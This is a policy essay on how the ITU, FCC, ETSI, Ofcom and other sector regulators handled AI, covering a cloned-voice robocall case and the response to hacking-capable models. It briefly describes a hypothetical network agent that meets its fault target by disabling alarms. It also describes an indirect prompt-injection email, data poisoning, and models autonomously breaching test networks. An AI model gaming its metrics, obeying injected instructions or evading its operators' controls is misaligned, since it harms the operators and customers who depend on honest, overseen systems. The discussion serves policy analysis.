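ITU members hold a plenipotentiary conference every four years to set the agency's work programme. The 2022 conference in Bucharest passed the agency's first resolution specifically on AI, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. In *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, members asked the agency to use AI to make networks more efficient and to encourage the networks that AI needs. They acknowledged "opportunities and challenges" but didn't name any danger from AI.

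The best chance of a resolution on AI safety came in 2024, when the ITU's standards assembly met in New Delhi. Asia-Pacific governments proposed one that September, in the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft new Resolution [APT-AI]* (2024). They defined AI safety much as a functional safety engineer might, as operating without "intolerable or unacceptable risks" in telecoms and without introducing hazards. They had in mind malfunction, misuse and unfair treatment of customers, so they had already reframed AI safety as something a telecoms engineer could work on.

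The assembly did not accept even this version. A group of mostly former Soviet states had submitted its own draft, and Australia, Canada and the United States another. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, notes in its record of the outcome, *ITU-T WTSA 2024* (2024), that several proposals were broad but that the approved text covers only AI in support of telecoms. The table compares the Asia-Pacific draft with ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which the assembly adopted.

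| | Asia-Pacific draft | Resolution 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To ensure AI "safety and trustworthiness" in telecoms | To use AI "in support of" telecoms |
| Main task for the technical committees | Write standards on safety and trustworthiness | Continue applying AI to telecoms |
| Dangers named | Malfunction, misuse, bias, hostile attacks | "Potential challenges", with no examples |
| Safety | The main subject | Only the word "safe", in the title of a UN resolution |
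| Trustworthiness | The other main subject | Two mentions |

At the ITU's 2025 development conference in Baku, members adopted an Egyptian proposal for technical help and training, mainly for developing countries (MEA Tech Watch, *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*). In September 2026, a policy forum in Nassau adopted five non-binding opinions. IT-Online (2026) lists their themes, which include sustainability and space connectivity but not AI.

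The plenipotentiary conference met again in Doha that November. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that members agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" AI, support international standards, and help developing countries build skills. The ITU has restricted the provisional text of the decisions to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The final wording could contain more about risk than the public summary, but nothing in the summary suggests that the decisions cover loss of control.

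### A dispute about the ITU's powers

A long argument over the ITU's role in governing the internet probably explains much of this caution. The ITU's original subject was international telecoms, but since 1998 its members have extended its work to information technology. Some governments want it to have more say over how the internet works. Others, along with many internet engineers, want to leave this to open groups that include companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. In 2012 the disagreement split a conference on the ITU's telecoms treaty.

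A broad resolution on AI could give the ITU a reason to expand further. Before the Doha conference, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) supported ITU studies of AI only if they stayed within the agency's "technical remit" and did not duplicate work done elsewhere. A delegate could therefore vote against an AI safety resolution to limit the ITU's role, without having any view on how dangerous AI is.

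### Standards and the UN dialogue

Technical committees could still have raised the subject. By March 2026 the ITU had published or was developing more than 470 AI standards and related documents, according to the secretary-general's annual *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). In 2024 the figure was about 220. They cover topics including managing 5G networks, predicting call quality, compressing images and measuring AI's effect on the environment.

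New work on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a person or company, comes closest to addressing advanced AI risk. It covers threats to agents, ways to establish trust, and identity management. If a phone company can tell which agent is making a request and who is responsible for it, the company can cut off an agent that misbehaves, whether someone has hijacked the agent or it has gone wrong by itself. However, the secretary-general describes this as security work and does not mention agents that evade their operators.

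Artificial general intelligence appears once in the secretary-general's account, as a topic in a report that an academic advisory body was writing. The warning therefore seems to have reached the ITU's conferences and an advisory group, but not its resolutions or its main standards programme. Since the members had heard the warning and had several chances to address it, the ITU counts as having ignored it, although its limited mandate is a fairly good excuse.

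The ITU also belongs to the joint secretariat of two newer UN bodies on AI. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others that was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, just before AI for Good. The other is an international scientific panel, which first met online in March 2026 and whose members the ITU helped to select. The panel could examine loss of control without stretching a telecoms mandate, but the ITU supports its work and does not decide its conclusions.

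Agreement on that wider subject is harder to reach. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee passed a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The US and the EU had both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Two days later the Doha conference ended with a consensus on AI. The ITU can agree on so much because almost any government can support training and compatible equipment, but for the same reason its resolutions contain very little about risk.

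### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their votes for the general election in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls using an AI copy of the voice. The calls showed the phone number of a well-known local Democrat, who had nothing to do with them.

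The FCC already had a law that seemed to cover AI calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers generally need the recipient's consent, except in an emergency or when another exemption applies. But Congress was thinking of recorded sales messages, and a company might have argued that an AI that holds a conversation is more like a live employee.

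The FCC rejected that argument in a declaratory ruling, which clarifies what an existing law means. It reasoned that a voice generated by AI is artificial because no person is speaking, and that the law has no exception for technology that imitates a live agent. The ruling still allows AI voices in calls made with the necessary consent, such as a clinic's appointment reminders to patients.

The FCC moved quickly:

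- **November 2023:** It opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls, including whether the 1991 law should apply.
- **Mid-January 2024:** Attorneys general from 26 states supported applying the law to AI voices.
- **21 January:** The fake Biden calls went out.
- **31 January:** The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed the ruling.
- **2 February:** The commissioners adopted it unanimously.
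- **8 February:** The FCC published it, and it took effect at once.

The FCC published its ruling only 18 days after the calls, but it had been working on the question since the previous autumn. The incident made the decision urgent and, in Kingdon's terms, opened a policy window for a solution that was already prepared.

The FCC also saved time by issuing the decision as a declaratory ruling on an existing law. To create a new duty, it normally has to propose a rule, collect comments, answer them and vote again. A declaratory ruling can skip most of these steps. In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules that would make callers disclose their use of AI, but it had not finished them when the administration changed five months later.

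### The penalties

Under the 1991 law, a person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that there had been between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. If everyone who received one had sued and won, the total would have been between

5,000 × $500 = $2.5 million and 25,000 × $1,500 = $37.5 million.

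The FCC and state attorneys general can also take action against callers.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, for displaying a false number with intent to cause harm. This would have been illegal even if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million. Phone companies must vouch for the numbers their customers display, and Lingo had given the false number the highest level of assurance without proper checks.

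Criminal law was less effective. New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He said he had meant to demonstrate the dangers of AI, and boasted that $500 had bought him about $5 million worth of attention and regulatory action.

The Supreme Court weakened the ruling somewhat in the same month when it decided, in a case about unwanted faxes, that federal trial courts do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. A company sued over an AI call can now ask the judge to interpret "artificial" independently of the FCC. It would probably lose that argument, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

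The FCC could act because Kramer used phone calls to spread the recording. If he had posted it on a website, neither the 1991 law nor the rules on displayed numbers would have applied. The ruling also doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, since a crude voice generator and a superintelligent system would need the same consent to make a call.

### The FCC and state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which is meant to limit state regulation of AI, gave the FCC a much less familiar task. Under the order, the Commerce Department must list state laws it considers too burdensome. Within 90 days of that list, the FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Biden's order had only encouraged the FCC to act.

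In September 2025, before the order, the FCC asked in an inquiry whether state AI laws were among the obstacles to building telecoms networks. It was requesting information and did not override any law.

Some of the state disclosure laws at stake deal directly with advanced AI risk. California's, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents and to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. If a federal standard replaced these duties, a telecoms regulator would be deciding what AI companies tell the public about loss of control. It would have taken on that role because of an order intended to reduce regulation, not because of the warnings.

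It is doubtful that the FCC has this power. The argument that it does relies mainly on section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it override state requirements that prevent companies from offering telecoms services. Phone companies increasingly use AI to run their networks, and conflicting state rules could make this harder. The FCC might use that reasoning against a state law that stopped an operator from managing its network with AI.

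It is much harder to apply to a law about companies that develop models. American law defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A chatbot, unlike a phone line, composes something new. In a 2019 decision about internet service, a federal appeals court also held that the FCC cannot override state law where it lacks authority to regulate.

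A presidential order cannot give the FCC this power, and courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Congress could grant the power, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The opponents have the stronger legal case because the FCC would have to extend a law written for telephones and broadcasting to a new subject. In the robocall ruling, it applied a law to a new way of doing what the law already covered.

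### From British guidance to a European standard

ETSI's members are mostly companies, along with governments and research organisations. In December 2025 it published EN 304 223, a standard on baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard has 13 principles, divided into 72 more detailed provisions, and covers five stages in the life of a system. Its requirements include the following:

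- **Design.** Developers and operators assess threats to the system and give it access to other systems only where it needs that access.
- **Development.** They protect and keep track of models, data and prompts, check their suppliers, and test security before release. Developers also provide digital fingerprints, so that a customer can check that nobody has altered a model.
- **Deployment.** Operators tell users how the system will use their data, and give them guidance on using it safely.
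- **Maintenance.** Developers provide security updates and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again. Operators keep logs of what the system and its users do.
- **End of life.** They dispose of models and data securely.

These requirements cover attacks that ordinary software security can miss. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, a customer could email a phone company a complaint containing a hidden instruction for the company's AI assistant to reveal other customers' records. Limiting the assistant's access to one account at a time would prevent most of the damage, even if the assistant followed the instruction.

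Under the standard, developers should also manage the security risks of functions a system does not need. This partly addresses the weakness in EASA's approach to language models that nominally do only one job.

The text came to ETSI from the British government. In November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart published guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The British technology department developed these into a draft code with 12 principles and asked for comments in May 2024. In January 2025 it published the final code, which added a 13th principle on disposing of data and models, and said it would take the code to ETSI. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April. National standards bodies then approved a revised version as a European standard.

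Britain had used this route before, when its 2018 code on the security of internet-connected household products became an ETSI specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020. In 2024 Britain made some of the voluntary code's provisions law, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords. The AI standard is also voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

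This is close to copying on Dolowitz and Marsh's scale. British officials promoted a written cybersecurity code and knew what they wanted ETSI to do with it. They did not pass on the summit's warning about loss of control, which ministers had left to the AI Safety Institute. EN 304 223 is about protecting AI from people, whereas models such as Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in 2026, create a need to protect people from AI.

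Ofcom deals with both problems through general duties on phone and internet companies. The companies do not normally need its permission to use AI, but they remain responsible for their networks. Under a 2021 law they must identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises", and Ofcom can fine them up to 10 per cent of their turnover. The law counts anything that harms a network's availability, performance or functionality as a compromise, so it covers an AI system that brings down a network by mistake, even if no attacker was involved. Ofcom can therefore deal with new technology without writing a new rule each time, but companies get less detail than they do from ETSI's standard.

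### One faulty agent under three frames

Suppose a phone company gives an AI agent the job of reducing reported faults on its network, and the agent finds it can do this by switching off alarms. This is reward hacking, and people who warn about advanced AI fear a larger version of it, in which a capable system defeats the checks on it.

| Frame | What it lets the body do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
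| Development (ITU) | Train the company's engineers and agree a way to identify agents on different networks | Any power to inspect the agent or order the company to stop it |
| Fraud (FCC's ruling) | Nothing, unless the agent calls someone with an artificial voice | What the agent does inside the network |
| Security (ETSI) | Ask the company to limit the agent's access, log its actions and look for unexpected behaviour | Whether the agent would work around these limits |

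Treating AI as a fraud issue gave the FCC the strongest powers, but over the narrowest subject. Treating it as a development issue let the ITU bring nearly every government together, but only on matters that hardly any of them would oppose. Treating it as a security issue would be the most useful here, even though ETSI wrote its requirements with attackers in mind, because an agent without access to the alarm controls cannot switch the alarms off, whatever its reason for trying. Logs also help if the company keeps them where the agent cannot change them.

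## From April 2026: sector regulators face AI models that can hack

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would use them carelessly or maliciously.

The announcement is a good test of regulators in the four sectors. It concerns what a general-purpose model can do, a subject they have mostly left to others. But the harm it describes is a cyberattack, and many companies in all four sectors already had legal duties to guard against cyberattacks, so a regulator could not easily reply that the matter was outside its remit.

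### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic attributes these results to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning.

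Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Most of the named partners were technology and security companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and the list included no carmaker, airline, medical device maker or phone company.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing its product as powerful. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes two skills that the announcement had combined, one of which is exploiting known flaws. Across about 15 tests, mostly of this skill, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months.

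The gain in the other skill, finding flaws, was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but it still expected that companies would have to repair their software much faster if such models became widely available.

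That is harder for regulated products than for a website. Suppose a maker of infusion pumps needs 60 days after a flaw becomes public to test a fix and get it into hospitals. If attackers need 45 days to learn to exploit the flaw, the pumps are exposed for 15 days. If an AI model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the pumps are exposed for 59 days, almost four times as long.

### Newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute put the two models at a similar level, though Epoch AI thinks some comparisons understated Mythos Preview because they used an early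 version or tests that were too easy. The institute also saw hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which would mean that a developer could produce a model that is good at hacking without intending to.

On 1 December the institute published results on a harder network, which it had designed as a security-conscious company might and without planting any way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the attempts were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as

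0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78 per cent.

That rate applies only to the conditions of the test. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released version against a company with a security team would face a much harder task. But developers choose what safeguards to use, and a stolen copy, or a similar model from a less careful developer, might not have them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability. OpenAI's definition of that level includes, for example, a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

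### Duties that were already in force

The table gives the main security duty in each sector and one limit on it.

| Sector | Rule | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | UN Regulation 155 | Run an approved system for managing cyber risk, watch for new threats, and report to the authority at least once a year | Does not apply in the United States |
| Aviation | EASA's Part-IS | Manage information security risks, detect incidents, respond and recover | Companies are still phasing it in |
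| Medical devices | Section 524B of the US device law | Plan for handling flaws, keep the device secure, and list its software components | Does not cover devices already on the market |
| Telecoms | Britain's 2021 telecoms security law | Identify and reduce the risk of security compromises | Other countries have their own rules |

Under Regulation 155, for example, a carmaker must keep its risk assessment current and check whether its protections still work against threats that have emerged since it designed the car. So a carmaker should have considered models like Mythos Preview even if no official mentioned them.

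Part-IS is similarly general. Slides from the European Business Aviation Association (EBAA, 2025) describe its duties as proportionate to the effect on aviation safety. It has applied to aircraft manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to airlines and most other organisations since 22 February 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's announcement. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, organisations have a further 18 months to reach full compliance, so many may still be building the required systems in summer 2027. EASA also checks the security of aircraft designs, shares information about threats and trains people. In the United States, the FAA set up a committee in May 2025 to work on cybersecurity rules, according to AviationPros' *Cybersecurity in Aviation's Digital Age*.

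The American duty for medical devices took effect in March 2023, and the trade guide MedDeviceGuide stresses that it is law, not a recommendation. The list of software components matters because Mythos Preview found flaws in open-source programs that many manufacturers use. A manufacturer with a good list can tell within minutes whether its device contains one of these programs. The accompanying guidance is not binding. The FDA last revised it two months before the announcement, in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026).

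The gap is older equipment, which hospitals often keep for many years. In a letter to the FDA on 26 May, Senator Cotton's office (2026) pointed out that the duty did not cover devices already on the market before the law. The letter's example was a Chinese-made patient monitor that strangers could control remotely. An AI model that easily finds old flaws makes this gap more dangerous.

Telecoms duties vary most between countries. EU operators must report serious incidents quickly under a general cybersecurity directive. In the United States, the FCC ruled in January 2025 that a 1994 wiretapping law required phone companies to secure their networks, then withdrew the ruling that November.

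### Who responded

Most of the documented responses came from trade bodies and central agencies. Ofcom is the only telecoms regulator in the table. The table does not cover vehicle regulators, so their absence does not show whether they responded.

| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Wording | Action | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | ACI EUROPE, the airports' trade body | "Mythos"-class AI | Sets expectations for technology suppliers | Anthropic's model |
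| June | Ofcom | Cites tests of how well AI models can hack | A citation in a paper about supporting growth | The AI Security Institute |
| Undated | Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations | "a systemic shift in risk" | Warns the health sector | Anthropic's model |
| Undated | Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit standards group | Threats have "fundamentally changed" | Will write guidance by the end of the year | Anthropic's models |
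| Reported 4 August | The EU's three financial supervisors | Cyber risks from advanced AI models | Stronger governance and resilience, more consistent supervision | Growing risk from AI models generally |
| Reported 2 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Resilience | Organisations should reassess theirs now | The AI Security Institute's test |

The *Open Letter on the Emergence of “Mythos”-Class AI Cyber Capabilities*, from the airport association ACI EUROPE, is the best evidence that the warning reached aviation, because it uses the name of one company's product for a whole category of threat. The travel site intravelreport (2026) reported the letter on 26 May, seven weeks after the announcement. ACI EUROPE reasoned that an airport depends on so many airlines, contractors and software companies that a weakness in one can disrupt the rest. ACI EUROPE has no legal power over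 these companies, but airports are large customers and can write security conditions into their contracts. The letter does not show what EASA and the FAA have told the companies they oversee.

Health organisations also acted without being ordered to. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* predicted that Chinese companies would match the model within six to 12 months. TechTarget quotes its warning that such tools would make sophisticated attacks easier to carry out. The Coalition for Health AI formed a group of nearly 100 leaders from hospitals, insurers and industry. The group plans to produce a tool for assessing the risk and defensive and offensive playbooks, according to MedTech Dive. The coalition cited Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model that is publicly available, as a reason for starting the group.

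The FDA said less in public. In early September the newest alert on its page *Cybersecurity* was from January 2025 and concerned patient monitors. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's list of notices from its device centre, has no title between 28 May and 24 September that mentions Mythos or hacking by AI. This is weak evidence about what officials thought, because the notices may mention subjects their titles don't, and the FDA may have spoken to manufacturers privately.

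The FDA's earlier alerts suggest that it had no specific problem to warn about, which is a better explanation than indifference. On 17 December 2021 it warned device makers about Log4j, a software component used in products of every kind, about a week after a serious flaw in it became public. The FDA can therefore react quickly to a threat that starts outside medicine. But in that case makers had a particular component to find and replace. Mythos Preview was a reason to expect many more flaws, and Anthropic was keeping most of them secret until developers had repaired them, so an alert in the FDA's usual form could not have named a device or recommended a correction.

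At an industry conference that October, FDA device officials told companies to watch for guidance on generative AI, as Reuter (2026) reports in *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed’s The MedTech Conference*. Given the FDA's August discussion paper, they probably meant guidance on devices that contain such AI, not on AI that attacks devices.

For comparison, Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) describes a joint statement by the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities. The statement came almost four months after Anthropic's announcement, later than the airports' letter, but these supervisors had legal authority and identified advanced models themselves as the source of the risk. Since January 2025 an EU law on digital resilience has required banks and insurers to manage technology risks, test their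 defences and report major incidents, so the supervisors could ask them to carry out existing duties better.

Central bodies also responded. The European Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity on 7 July, and Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) notes Europe's reliance on American developers. In December, the British cyber agency addressed its advice to organisations generally, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Such a general warning may make a sector regulator less likely to issue its own.

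### Whether a legal duty made the difference

The FDA had one of the clearest legal powers but issued no visible alert, which counts against the idea that regulators' existing duties made the warning travel faster. ACI EUROPE and the Coalition for Health AI, which are not regulators, both named Mythos.

However, the duties fall on companies, and the public sees little of their effects. A carmaker that rewrites its risk assessment because of Mythos tells its approval authority, not the public. A well-written general duty may also reduce the number of public statements, because officials do not need to announce a threat that companies must already look for. Counting statements could therefore make the best-prepared sector look the least interested. Audit findings or the dates of companies' revised risk assessments would be better evidence, but most of these are confidential.

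Access to the model is another possible explanation. A bank was among the named partners, and financial supervisors responded. Hospitals felt left out. In Becker’s Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida says health care "appears absent from the partner list". But the health sector still responded, and exclusion may have made hospitals more anxious. Hospitals could also still benefit from the work, because the Linux Foundation was a partner and many medical devices run Linux. The makers of those devices could use the repairs without access to the model. In October Anthropic also opened an expanded programme to qualifying security professionals.

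A demonstrated ability probably mattered more. Bostrom's readers had to imagine a superintelligent machine, but software developers had received reports of real flaws and fixed them. Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre responded to tests by a government institute, not to a company's announcement. The product's name also helped. ACI EUROPE wrote of "Mythos"-class AI, although GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and a less memorable name. Finance had a legal duty, a partner with access, a demonstrated threat and a name for it all at once, so it is impossible to tell from its response which was decisive.

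The warning was also easy for regulators to understand, because every sector already had plans for human attackers and its officials could treat the model as a better tool for them. That approach covers misuse, the more immediate danger, but not a model that breaks into systems without being asked, even though the same skills would help a model get past its own operator's restrictions. A phone company preparing for criminals who use AI will strengthen its network against outside attacks, but may have no plan for an AI agent that is already inside with valid passwords.
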